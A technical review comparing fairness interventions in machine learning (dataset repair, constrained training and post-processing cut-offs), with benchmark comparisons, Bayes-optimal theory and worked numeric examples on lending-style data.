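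This baseline is fairly easy to beat. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.85 and accepts 30% of one group and 10% of the other, and 75% of people have the unfavourable label. Replacing half the predictions with rejections leaves an expected accuracy of 0.80 and acceptance rates of 15% and 5%. The demographic parity difference falls from 20 points to 10, but DI is still 0.33. So on datasets where most labels are unfavourable, such as Adult, the baseline appears fairer by demographic parity difference without improving DI.

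The best method also depended heavily on the task. Calmon's repair had the best trade-off in 77% of cases on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but in none of the cases on Adult or German Credit. Feldman's repair had the best trade-off in 50% of cases on that same COMPAS task and in none on the bank marketing data. Six of the eight tasks come from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that all five of the study's datasets ship with the AIF360 toolkit, and that comparative studies generally reuse the same few benchmarks.

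### Equal limits on disparity

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared accuracy at fixed limits on disparity. It tested four repairs, five constrained methods and the post-processing method that Cruz and Hardt developed. On each dataset, every method used the same neural network, whose settings the researchers had chosen for the best performance without any fairness method.

Data Repairer, one of the repairs, has an adjustable strength and aims to remove the correlation between the features and S. Defrance and colleagues tried 11 strengths between 0.1 and 5, a very wide range, since any value above 1 on Feldman's scale would move people's feature values past the target. The other methods had 7 to 11 settings each.

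They measured disparity by comparing each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. A limit of 0.10 means every group's rate is within 10% of the overall rate, so the DI between any two groups is at least 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. At a limit of 0.50, one group's rate could be as low as a third of another's.

The table shows the best accuracy at each limit for predicting who has public health insurance, using census data on 1.1 million people. The ordinary network was 78.8% accurate. A dash means no setting met the limit. The "penalty methods" are the four constrained methods other than reductions, including one that uses an adversary.

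| Groups | Limit | Data Repairer | Best other repair | Best penalty method | Reductions algorithm | Group-specific cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, age and race separately | 0.50 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| Sex, age and race separately | 0.30 | – | – | – | 72.3% | 78.3% |
| Sex, age and race separately | 0.10 | – | – | – | 49.6% | 77.5% |
| Combinations of sex, age and race | 1.00 | 77.6% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 72.3% | 78.8% |
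| Combinations of sex, age and race | 0.75 | 77.1% | – | – | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| Combinations of sex, age and race | 0.50 | – | – | – | 72.3% | 78.3% |

At the loosest limits, the best repair and the best penalty method are nearly tied. Only the reductions algorithm and group-specific cut-offs meet the stricter limits, apart from one case where Data Repairer meets a limit that no penalty method does. The table therefore shows a large advantage for post-processing, as in Cruz and Hardt's study, but no general advantage for constrained training over repair.

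The results for the reductions algorithm look suspicious. It loses more than six points of accuracy even at the loosest limits, where the other methods lose almost nothing. Cruz and Hardt used the same prediction task and software package, and found that the algorithm was one of the two best constrained methods when combined with gradient boosting. The low accuracy here may therefore reflect how the algorithm worked with this neural network, rather than an unavoidable tradeoff between accuracy and fairness.

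Defrance and colleagues also measured fairness on the scores themselves, before applying a cut-off. They measured performance as the chance that a random person with a favourable label scores higher than a random person with an unfavourable one. This was 81.2% for the ordinary network. One penalty method met every demographic parity limit without loss of performance. The repair methods had difficulty meeting the strictest limits, and learned fair representations met some of them only when performance fell to 63.0%. Defrance and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to reach very low disparity with repair.

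That conclusion is sound for scores, but the same penalty method met neither of the stricter limits on decisions in the table. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal acceptance rates, and the same is true of Zafar's covariance. Constrained training has a clear advantage when the methods are compared only on scores, but most of that advantage disappears once the scores become decisions.

Constrained training also had an advantage when the measure was equal true positive rates. The prejudice remover and the adversarial method achieved efficient trade-offs on this measure even though they can't target it directly, while the repairs met fewer of its stricter limits. Defrance and colleagues think these constrained methods may address bias at a "deeper" level, but their experiments don't test that explanation.

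### Healthcare data

*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) focused on medical predictions such as diabetes, stroke and death from sepsis. They tested five repairs, including Feldman's, three constrained methods and four post-processing methods. They report that improving fairness often reduces performance somewhat, but not always and not in proportion, and that some methods improved fairness with minimal loss. They mainly aimed to find the best technique within each stage, so the study isn't designed to show which stage works best.

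The study trained 792 combinations, covering 12 techniques, 6 models and 11 pairs of a dataset and a sensitive attribute. It reports 69,696 experimental configurations because it scored each combination in 88 ways, counting every fairness and performance measure separately. This count makes it look much larger than earlier work.

Some of the datasets are too small for precise fairness measurements. The sepsis data cover 878 patients, of whom about 35 died. With five folds, each test set contains about seven deaths, and only about three of these would be women if men and women died at the same rate. Three women are too few to rank methods by their true positive rate for women.

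The fairness threshold is also too loose when a model flags few people. Criscuolo and colleagues count a model as fair if the normalized disparity is below 0.15, which means 15 percentage points for differences between acceptance rates. About half of the people in the stroke data live in rural areas, and only 5% of people in the data had a stroke. If a model flags 5% of people and all of them are rural, the difference is only about 10 points, so the model passes. It would fail the study's alternative measure, which requires a ratio of at least 0.74.

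### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between repair and constrained training should meet five conditions:

- Both approaches use the same kind of underlying model, or the researchers correct for the difference, for example by unprocessing.
- The researchers compare accuracy at the same level of remaining disparity.
- Each approach gets the same amount of tuning, for the underlying model as well as for the fairness setting.
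- Each method aims at the fairness measure that the study uses to score it.
- Each method has the same access to S when it makes decisions about new people.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers image classifiers and models that combine images with text, found that the learning rate and the choice of optimizer affect both fairness and performance. Using the same learning rate and optimizer for every method can therefore leave some methods better tuned than others, which makes the comparison unfair. This problem may also have affected Islam and colleagues' test with five downstream models.

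The methods must also be compared on the same cleaned data and splits. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of constrained methods only, attributes differing results in earlier research to inconsistent data processing and splits, and standardizes both.

Shared software makes studies more consistent but can also spread errors. Chen and colleagues took most of their methods from AIF360, as did Criscuolo and colleagues. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which tests all three stages on synthetic data designed to protect privacy, uses the same toolkit because its implementations are standardized and widely used. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) builds a new test framework for repair on top of AIF360, because repair has lacked standard evaluation tools. A weakness in one AIF360 method could therefore affect several studies, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

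None of the five main studies meets all the conditions, and none gives every method equal access to S, the group label. Feldman's repair and group-specific cut-offs require S for each new person, while reweighing and several constrained methods don't. Friedler and colleagues' study is the only one where all the methods had a similar fairness target, but it didn't compare them at equal disparity.

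| Study | Same underlying model? | Same disparity? | Equal tuning? | Methods aim at the measure used? | Equal access to S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | Partly: several models after repair, but constrained methods have their own | No | Partly: fairness settings tuned, ordinary models left at defaults | Yes, for DI | No |
| Cruz and Hardt | Yes, through unprocessing | Yes | Mostly: 50 random draws per combination, but very different computing time | No: the repairs don't aim at equalized odds | No |
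| Chen and colleagues | Partly: seven ordinary models, but constrained methods train new ones | No: scored against a crude baseline | No tuning of the ordinary models or the repair level | No: four measures for methods with different targets | No |
| Defrance and colleagues | Yes: one neural network per dataset | Yes | Partly: 7 to 11 fairness settings each, but network tuned only without a fairness method | Partly: most can aim at demographic parity, fewer at equal true positive rates | No |
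| Criscuolo and colleagues | Partly: six ordinary models, but constrained methods train new ones | No: one pass mark of 0.15 | No: fixed model settings | No: 11 measures for methods with different targets | No |

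## Is the advantage of constrained training one of principle or of control?

The advantage of constrained training is mostly one of control. In theory, weighting the training data correctly produces the same classifier as constraining the training. But finding the correct weights requires training a model and measuring its predictions. Constrained training usually includes that feedback, while most repairs run once, before a model exists. Repairs that change feature values also have a disadvantage in principle, because they are designed to stop every possible model from detecting S, which can reduce accuracy more than parity requires.

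### Where an advantage could come from

Feedback is the most general reason. The reductions algorithm measures the groups' acceptance rates after every round and corrects the weights. A repair that runs once has no such check, and data that look fair can still produce an unfair model. In an extreme example from *Beyond Privacy* (2023), someone copies a real dataset but replaces each person's S with a random value. The copy looks fair because S is unrelated to everything else in it. But the features and labels are unchanged, so a model trained on them still discriminates indirectly against real people.

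*Synthetic Data* (2022) explains that a predictor is fair only for a particular distribution of features, so one trained on altered data may not be fair when applied to real data. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) therefore distinguishes "naively fair" data, which meet a fairness condition themselves, from data constructed so that models trained on them make fair predictions. Feldman's repair avoids part of this problem by transforming new applicants' records too, but the remaining disparity can depend on the model trained on the repaired data.

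Dataset repair also has difficulty equalizing error rates. A repair can give both groups the same share of favourable labels before training, but true positive rates do not exist until a model has accepted some qualified people and rejected others. This probably explains why methods aimed at equalized odds are so often constrained methods or post-processing.

Other weaknesses affect only some repairs. Feldman's method treats each feature separately, so it leaves combinations of features that reveal S, as in the earlier example of income and savings. It can also remove information that helps to predict the label. Reweighing doesn't change the features, so it removes no information from them, but it also leaves those combinations in place.

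| Possible reason for an advantage | Repairs affected | Would feedback from the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the model's predictions | All repairs that run once | Yes |
| Error rates don't exist before the model | All repairs that run once | Yes |
| Combinations of features still reveal S | Repairs that treat features one at a time, such as Feldman's, or leave them unchanged, such as reweighing | Partly for Feldman's repair, yes for reweighing |
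| The repair removes useful information | Repairs that change features to hide S | Only by showing when to repair less |

### How hiding group membership can waste accuracy

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's income and savings, measured in thousands of dollars above or below the average. The privileged and unprivileged groups are the same size, and within each group income and savings are independent and normally distributed. Among privileged applicants, the standard deviation is 1 for income and 3 for savings. Among unprivileged applicants, it is 3 for income and 1 for savings. An applicant repays if income and savings, measured this way, add up to more than zero.

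Half of each group repays. A classifier that adds the two numbers is right every time and accepts half of each group, so its DI is 1. Reweighing would leave every weight at 1, and a demographic parity constraint would have no effect.

Feldman's full repair, however, gives both features a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. It doubles privileged applicants' incomes and reduces their savings by a third, and does the opposite for unprivileged applicants. People with different outcomes can now have identical records:

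| Applicant | Original income and savings | Repaired income and savings | Repays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | +1 and −1.5 | +2 and −1 | No |
| Unprivileged | +3 and −0.5 | +2 and −1 | Yes |

Without S, no model can tell these two applicants apart, so accuracy on the repaired data can reach at most about 85%, and DI is still 1. The repair lowered accuracy by 15 points without improving parity, because it removed differences between the groups that did not affect their acceptance rates.

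This loss comes from hiding S, which ensures demographic parity for any downstream model that doesn't use S. That guarantee may justify the loss if a public body releases one dataset to many companies. But a lender that trains a single model needs only that model's decisions to be fair.

### The most accurate classifier at a given disparity

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, worked out the best that any method could do. They assume that the engineer knows each person's true probability η of having a favourable label, given the person's features and group. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with η above 0.5. With a limit on the demographic parity difference, the most accurate rule has a different cut-off for each group:

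Accept if η > 1/2 + (2a − 1) · t / (2pₐ)

Here a is 1 for the privileged group and 0 for the unprivileged group, and pₐ is group a's share of the population. The number t depends on the slack. It is zero if the ordinary rule already meets the limit and moves away from zero as the limit gets stricter.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. Both problems require maximizing one total while keeping another within a limit. Accepting a person instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2η − 1 and changes the disparity by an amount that depends only on the size of the person's group. The best rule makes the changes that lose the least accuracy per unit of disparity removed.

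Suppose 70% of people are privileged, 30% are unprivileged and t is 0.06. The privileged cut-off is 0.5 + 0.06/1.4 = 0.543, and the unprivileged cut-off is 0.5 − 0.06/0.6 = 0.400. The table shows what happens in a population of 100 if the lender changes its decision about one person right at the cut-off:

| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.543 | 0.400 |
| Expected loss of accuracy | 0.086 points | 0.200 points |
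| Reduction in disparity | 1.43 points | 3.33 points |
| Accuracy lost per point of disparity | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Changing a decision in the unprivileged group loses more accuracy, but it also reduces disparity more because the group is smaller. The accuracy lost per point of disparity removed is t in both groups. If it were higher in one group, the lender could move both cut-offs and get the same disparity with fewer errors.

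The formula follows from the paper's general theorem. A corollary there omits the 2 in front of pₐ, which would give cut-offs of 0.586 and 0.300 in this example. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) restates the rule with the 2. Omitting the 2 only changes the scale of t, so an engineer who finds t by measuring disparity ends up with the same classifier.

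Other fairness conditions also lead to group-specific cut-offs. For equal true positive rates, the cut-off is 1/(2 − (2a − 1) · t/pₐ₁), where pₐ₁ is the share of the population that belongs to group a and has a favourable label. If 40% of the privileged group and 20% of the unprivileged group have favourable labels, these shares are 0.28 and 0.06, and t = 0.06 gives cut-offs of 0.560 and 0.333. Equalized odds needs two numbers like t, one for each error rate.

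### Why the last step towards parity costs most

Zeng and colleagues also proved that the loss of accuracy is convex in the reduction in disparity, so each further reduction of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The first decisions to change are those about people with η close to 0.5, because changing them hardly affects accuracy. Accepting someone with η = 0.49 instead of rejecting them lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.02, while accepting someone with η = 0.40 lowers it by 0.2.

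They illustrated this with simulated data for which they could calculate the best possible accuracy. Reducing the gap in true positive rates from 30 to 20 points lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. Removing the next 10 points of the gap lowers it by another 0.8, and removing the last 10 lowers it by another 1.4. Comparing methods at different levels of slack, one of the mistakes that Cruz and Hardt identified, therefore distorts the results most near full parity.

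### Three ways to reach the same cut-offs

Post-processing applies the cut-offs directly to an ordinary model's estimated probabilities. Zeng and colleagues show that constrained training and repair can produce the same decisions.

The constrained method changes the weight given to each kind of error. If a group's cut-off is H, wrongly accepting one of its members has weight H and wrongly rejecting one has weight 1 − H. A classifier that minimizes the total weighted error accepts people exactly when their probability of a positive label is above H.

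Their repair, fair up- and down-sampling, changes how often each kind of record appears in the training data. It multiplies the number of favourable labels in a group by 1 − H and the number of unfavourable labels by H. In the example, the weights are:

| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a favourable label | 0.457 | 0.600 |
| Weight of an unfavourable label | 0.543 | 0.400 |
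| Favourable weight divided by unfavourable weight | 0.842 | 1.5 |

Multiplying a person's odds by the ratio in the last row gives their odds in the resampled data. An unprivileged applicant with a probability of 0.40 has odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1, which is a probability of 0.5. An ordinary classifier trained on the new data, with its usual cut-off of 0.5, therefore applies a cut-off of 0.400 to the original probabilities:

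| Applicant | Original probability | Probability after resampling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 0.53 | 0.487 | Reject |
| Privileged | 0.60 | 0.558 | Accept |
| Unprivileged | 0.45 | 0.551 | Accept |
| Unprivileged | 0.35 | 0.447 | Reject |

Sampling a record more often has the same average effect on training as weighting its errors more heavily. Repair by resampling and constrained training by reweighting are therefore almost the same procedure implemented in different software, and neither can have an advantage in principle over the other. The reductions algorithm also searches for such weights.

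Kamiran and Calders's original reweighing doesn't quite reach the best trade-off. In the earlier loan example with 200 applicants, its ratios of favourable to unfavourable weight are 0.643 and 1.714. For a flexible model that uses S, these correspond to cut-offs of 0.609 and 0.368. When the groups are the same size, the best cut-offs are equally far from 0.5, but these are 0.109 and 0.132 away. A bigger limitation of reweighing is that the engineer can't choose how much disparity remains.

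The sampling method allows that choice, but only with feedback from trained classifiers. The engineer picks a value of t, resamples the data, trains a classifier and measures its disparity. If the disparity is too large, the engineer moves t further from zero, and a binary search soon finds a suitable value. The same procedure works for error rates, because each round produces a trained model.

### When Feldman's repair is also optimal

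Full repair of a single feature can also produce the best classifier. Suppose credit score is the only feature, and a higher score means a higher probability of repayment in both groups. Full repair gives the same score to people who have the same rank within their own group. A model trained on the repaired scores without S then estimates the average of the two groups' repayment probabilities at each rank, weighted by group size.

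Suppose the probability at the 60th percentile is 0.543 in the privileged group and 0.400 in the unprivileged group, with the same 70:30 split as before. The weighted average is 0.7 · 0.543 + 0.3 · 0.400 = 0.5, so the model uses these two probabilities as its cut-offs, as in the formula, and gives loans to the top 40% of each group. No other classifier with full parity is more accurate.

With several features, the best classifier ranks people within their group by overall probability of repayment. Feldman's method ranks them by each feature separately, which is why it lost 15 points of accuracy in the example with income and savings. The single-feature result also holds only at λ = 1, because partial repair doesn't generally produce the best cut-offs for the remaining disparity.

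### How well the theory holds up in experiments

Zeng and colleagues first tested their methods under favourable conditions, using simulated data for which the best rule is linear within each group. They trained logistic regressions on 10,000 people and tested them on another 5,000. The table compares the repair with the best possible accuracy. Their constrained and post-processing methods were within 0.1 points of the repair in every row.

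| Allowed gap | Acceptance rates: best possible | Acceptance rates: repair | True positive rates: best possible | True positive rates: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| 20 points | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| 10 points | 73.6% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| 0 points | 72.7% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The two columns on the right show that an engineer can use repair to target an error rate if they tune the repair against a trained model. With an allowed gap of 10 points, the measured gap in true positive rates averaged 10.1 points.

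They then trained small neural networks on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of law school applicants, repeating each experiment 50 times with new random splits. The table shows how closely each method matched the demographic parity difference that the researchers asked for, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Target | Repair | Constrained | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
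| Adult | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Adult | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Adult | 16 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 6 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| COMPAS | 12 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| COMPAS | 24 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 23.3 |

On average, the repair controlled disparity about as well as the constrained method. Single runs were less reliable, especially on COMPAS. The standard deviation there was between 2 and 5 points for every method, so an engineer who asked for a gap of 6 points could easily get 3 or 9.

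To save time, the researchers trained one network for a quarter of the planned time, then adjusted t 15 times during the rest of the run, instead of training a new network for each value of t. This gave them control over the repair, but it sacrificed the main convenience of repair, its independence from the downstream model.

They also compared their methods with six existing ones, two from each stage. Their repair had a better trade-off than both existing repairs. FAWOS, which adds synthetic records of unprivileged people with favourable labels, lost more accuracy than theirs at every level of disparity. Feldman's method had satisfactory accuracy but didn't reach parity.

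That result is weak evidence against Feldman's method. The researchers varied λ only from 0.05 to 0.95, so they never tried full repair. They also describe the method as changing labels by aligning the groups' estimated probabilities, whereas Feldman and colleagues change feature values and keep the labels, so it is unclear which version they ran.

Among constrained methods, the paper's own method did best on COMPAS and about as well as the others on the remaining datasets. Adversarial training didn't get close to parity. A method that adds a penalty based on smoothed acceptance rates suddenly lost accuracy as disparity neared zero. So constrained training doesn't guarantee good control either. The three post-processing methods performed similarly, as one would expect if they all estimate the same cut-offs.

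### Repairing all the features together

Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, address one weakness of Feldman's repair by moving all the features jointly. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It finds a distribution between those of the groups, called the Wasserstein barycenter, and moves every group towards it. A level from 0 to 1, much like λ, sets how far the groups move. The method also adjusts the labels in the training data.

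Calculating the exact barycenter is slow with many features, so the practical version matches only the groups' means, variances and correlations. For normally distributed data, that is enough to remove all information about S. Suppose income and savings each have the same normal distribution in two groups of equal size, but their correlation is 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. Feldman's repair would change nothing, while full joint repair would give both groups a correlation of zero.

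Joint repair can still waste accuracy, because it has to remove information about S from the features even when the predictions would have been equal without repair. In the example where the groups differed in the spread of their income and savings, it would make the same changes as Feldman's method and lose the same 15 points of accuracy.

For numerical predictions, Xu and Strohmer proved that the best trade-off between disparity and loss is a straight line. Moving each group's predictions a given fraction of the way to the barycenter removes that fraction of the disparity and adds the same fraction of the total loss. This is consistent with the rising loss that Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban found, because Xu and Strohmer use a different measure, the square root of the added squared error. Suppose a model predicts grades that are 20 points higher for one of two equal groups at every rank. Moving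 everyone 10 points toward the other group gives full parity and adds 100 to the mean squared error. Moving everyone 5 points halves the gap and adds only 25, so the second half of the reduction adds three times as much squared error as the first.

The proof covers changes to a finished model's predictions. When the engineer partially repairs the training data instead, the method only approximates the best trade-off. The method also measures disparity by the distance between the groups' predictions, not by acceptance rates, so a lender can't use it to find the repair level that would give a DI of 0.8.

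In tests on Adult and COMPAS with logistic regression and random forests, the joint repair consistently produced less disparity and better predictions than Calmon's optimized repair. Learned fair representations sometimes came close to the same trade-off curve, but the engineer couldn't predict where on the curve a given representation would end up. Xu and Strohmer didn't test Feldman's repair or any constrained method, so their results don't show whether joint repair closes the gap with constrained training.

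In predicting law students' grades, the repair and an exact post-processing method gave similar results, but the repair took about 0.8 seconds and the post-processing more than 6,000. For this kind of numerical prediction, *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) shows that post-processing a good ordinary model is optimal in the worst case, so engineers can concentrate on improving that model. The proof doesn't extend to yes-or-no decisions.

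### A proof that seems to favour repair

*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) proves that pre-processing beats post-processing under fairly mild conditions. Its pre-processing changes the records that go into a trained classifier and leaves the training data alone, so it isn't dataset repair in the usual sense.

Suppose the classifier always rejects one particular record and always accepts another. The pre-processor can then get either decision for an applicant by replacing the applicant's record with one of these two. It can base that choice on all of the applicant's features, so it is in effect a new classifier that uses the old one only to output its decisions. Post-processing in this paper has only the yes-or-no decision and S, so the pre-processor can correct errors that post-processing can't detect.

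Post-processing that uses estimated probabilities, as Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban do, has much more information to work with than a yes-or-no decision provides. The proof therefore doesn't contradict their result that all three stages can reach the same classifier, and it doesn't compare either stage with constrained training.

### Decisions without the sensitive attribute

Group-specific cut-offs require S for each new applicant, which the law may not allow. Zeng and colleagues extend their result to the case where S is available for training but not for decisions. The best rule then uses the probability q that someone with the applicant's features is privileged:

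Accept if Pr(Y=1 | features) > 1/2 + (t/2) · (q/p₁ − (1 − q)/p₀)

With the same group shares and t = 0.06, the cut-off moves gradually between the two earlier values:

| Probability of being privileged | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.429 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 0.543 |

If a person's features don't help predict their group, their q is 0.7, the privileged share of the population, and their cut-off is the ordinary 0.5. The rule uses less information than one that uses S, so it can't be more accurate at the same disparity.

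Repair can also produce this rule. If the engineer gives the training records the four weights from the sampling example and trains a flexible model without S, the model's usual cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to exactly these cut-offs on the original data. For instance, people with a q of 0.2 face a cut-off of 0.2 · 0.543 + 0.8 · 0.400 = 0.429. The engineer would have to choose t again, because the same value leaves a different disparity when the model can't use S. But a ban on using S for decisions doesn't by itself give constrained training an advantage over reweighting, though it does rule out Feldman's repair, which needs S to transform each new record.

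Post-processing can also work without S. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a method that estimates the probability of each combination of group and label from a person's features, then applies a linear rule to those estimates. It handles both demographic parity and equalized odds. Its success depends on how accurately the engineer can estimate both group membership and the label.

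### When the equivalence breaks down

The theory assumes unlimited data, but in practice engineers must estimate every quantity in the formula. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes the post-processing version, which fits an ordinary model for each group and uses its estimates in the cut-off rule. A separate model for a small group has few examples to learn from, and errors in its probabilities affect both accuracy and parity.

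Sharma and colleagues calculated how many examples are enough to estimate the cut-offs to a given precision. For demographic parity at a fixed t, the main term in their bound is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the group's share of the population. By that formula, a group that makes up 10% of the population needs 81 times as much data as one that makes up 30%. The true requirement may be much lower, because the bound gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum. But the calculation also assumes that the engineer already knows everyone's true probability, which is usually harder to estimate than the cut-offs.

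Their experiments suggest that existing methods could still improve. On simulated data, a set of labelled images and Adult, they estimated the lowest possible error at each level of disparity and compared it with the results of several methods. One of these, the reductions algorithm, consistently made more errors than the estimated minimum. On Adult, however, the probabilities used to estimate the minimum came from a logistic regression, so the estimate's accuracy depends on that model's.

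The theory also assumes a model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. Suppose a lender trains one simple linear model for both groups. Extra weight on qualified unprivileged applicants then changes the coefficients for everyone, and the resulting cut-offs may be far from the intended ones. The total weight of each group also matters, although it makes no difference to a flexible model that uses S. Constrained training has to work with the same simple model, but a method that measures actual acceptance rates can at least detect the error and adjust.

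Finally, the basic formula assumes that almost nobody is exactly at a cut-off. This can fail when there are only a few features with a few values each, because many people then have identical records. Moving the cut-off past them changes all their decisions at once, and the gap may jump from too large to too small. Zeng and colleagues show that the best classifier must then decide some of these cases at random. An ordinary classifier can't do that, even with reweighting or different error costs, so an engineer who wants the exact level of disparity has to randomize some decisions after training.

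## What happens to accuracy and fairness as the repair level rises?

Raising the repair level usually brings the groups' acceptance rates closer together and makes predictions somewhat less accurate. The size of both effects depends on the dataset, the downstream model, and whether the engineer repairs the training data, the new cases, or both. In Feldman and colleagues' tests, full repair lowered their measure of accuracy by about 2 points on Adult and 22 on German Credit.

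### The original experiments

Feldman and colleagues repaired Adult for sex, German Credit for age (split at 25) and the Ricci firefighters' exam results for race. They raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with both geometric and combinatorial repair, which gave 21 versions of each dataset. They then trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and naive Bayes on these versions, with equal weight on the two labels.

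They measured correctness by utility, which is 1 minus the balanced error rate for predicting the label. Utility is the average of the share of people with a favourable label whom the model accepts and the share of people with an unfavourable label whom it rejects. A rule that rejects everyone has a utility of only 0.5, the same as random guessing, even on Adult, where its accuracy is high.

All three datasets started with a DI below 0.8, and repair raised each of them above that level. The paper charts DI against utility, but its text doesn't give the λ at which DI passed 0.8. With the support vector machine, full repair reduced utility from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on German Credit, which made the model useless on that dataset. The decline on German Credit was no longer steady once DI had passed 0.8.

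Islam and colleagues later found that full repair of German Credit lost only four points, but they repaired the data with respect to sex and measured accuracy. Accepting every applicant in that dataset gives an accuracy of about 0.70, so accuracy had little room to fall.

More repair didn't always make treatment more equal. At some partial repair levels, DI rose above 1, meaning the model accepted the unprivileged group at the higher rate. Feldman and colleagues count these results as unfair to the majority.

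Unlike the other two curves, the Ricci curve does not involve a trained model. Feldman and colleagues kept a fixed pass mark of 70 and treated its decisions on the original scores as correct. Utility therefore starts at 1, and every decision that repair changes counts as an error. The curve shows how repair moves people across the pass mark, not how much a model can learn from repaired scores.

With naive Bayes on Adult, DI kept rising with further repair even after a separate naive Bayes model could no longer predict sex from the features better than chance. An engineer who stopped repairing at that point would have stopped too early. When Feldman and colleagues repaired Adult for sex and race together, the loss of utility was close to the larger of the two separate losses rather than their sum. They think the size of the dataset helped, because each subgroup was still large.

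### The claim to beat rival methods

Feldman and colleagues also reported that, at any chosen level of fairness, some version of their repair was more accurate than the competing methods. This conflicts with the 2021 benchmark, which ranked constrained training above repair, and is a stronger claim than Friedler and colleagues made in their later study, which found no method best overall.

Repair was compared with learned fair representations, a naive Bayes classifier based on Kamiran and Calders's work, and the prejudice remover. Of these three, only the prejudice remover uses constrained training. The comparison did not include Zafar's covariance constraint and the reductions algorithm, which did well in later tests.

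The comparison also favoured repair, because part of its apparent advantage came from the downstream model. Feldman and colleagues took the rivals' results from Zemel and colleagues' experiments, which used different models. Even before any repair, their own logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the one Zemel and colleagues had used as a baseline. Feldman and colleagues suggest that weighting the labels equally may explain the difference.

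The second problem is that repair had up to 63 results per dataset, from three models and 21 versions of the data, while each rival had a single setting. The best of 63 results on one test set will look good partly by chance. The experiment does show that varying λ gives an engineer a range of useful options, but it is weak evidence that repair beats constrained training.

### Moving everyone part of the way, or some people all the way

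Geometric repair at λ = 0.5 moves every value halfway to its target. *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory* (Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues, 2019) proposes random repair, which instead fully repairs the records of half the people, chosen at random, and leaves the others unchanged. A preprint by the same four researchers (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) contains the proofs and a test on Adult.

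Their argument uses the total variation distance d between the two groups' features. This is the largest gap in acceptance rates that any decision rule based on those features could produce. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if the features reveal S perfectly. If a classifier accepts a share a of the unprivileged group, it can accept at most a + d of the privileged group, so:

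DI ≥ a / (a + d)

For example, if a is 20% and d is 0.05, DI is at least 0.8.

Geometric repair may leave d unchanged until λ is very high. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other's between 10 and 11. Repair shrinks the gap between people of equal rank from 10 points to 10 · (1 − λ). The ranges don't overlap until this gap falls below 1, so a model can still identify everyone's group at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0.95, d is 0.5, and it reaches 0 only at full repair.

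Random repair gives everyone the same probability λ of receiving a fully repaired record. Fully repaired records have the same distribution in both groups, so only the unrepaired records can reveal S, and d is at most 1 − λ. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) also notes that random repair controls this distance tightly, while geometric repair doesn't.

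The limit is still too conservative to be a practical guide. To guarantee a DI of 0.8, 1 − λ must be at most a/4. That requires a λ of at least 0.90 if the model accepts 40% of the unprivileged group, and at least 0.95 if it accepts 20%. Most datasets start with a d well below 1, so a lower λ is often enough.

For a classifier that stays fixed while the data change, the effect is exact. At level λ, the expected demographic parity difference is 1 − λ times the original one, and the expected error is a weighted average:

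Error at λ = (1 − λ) · error on original records + λ · error on fully repaired records

The earlier example with six applicants and a fixed cut-off of 32 shows how the two methods differ. For random repair, the table uses the average acceptance rates over many draws:

| λ | DI, geometric repair | DI, random repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
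| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Geometric repair skips a DI of 0.8, while random repair passes through every intermediate value. However, random repair chooses which records to repair at random, so two applicants from the same group with identical records can get different scores, and a weaker applicant can overtake a stronger one whose record was repaired.

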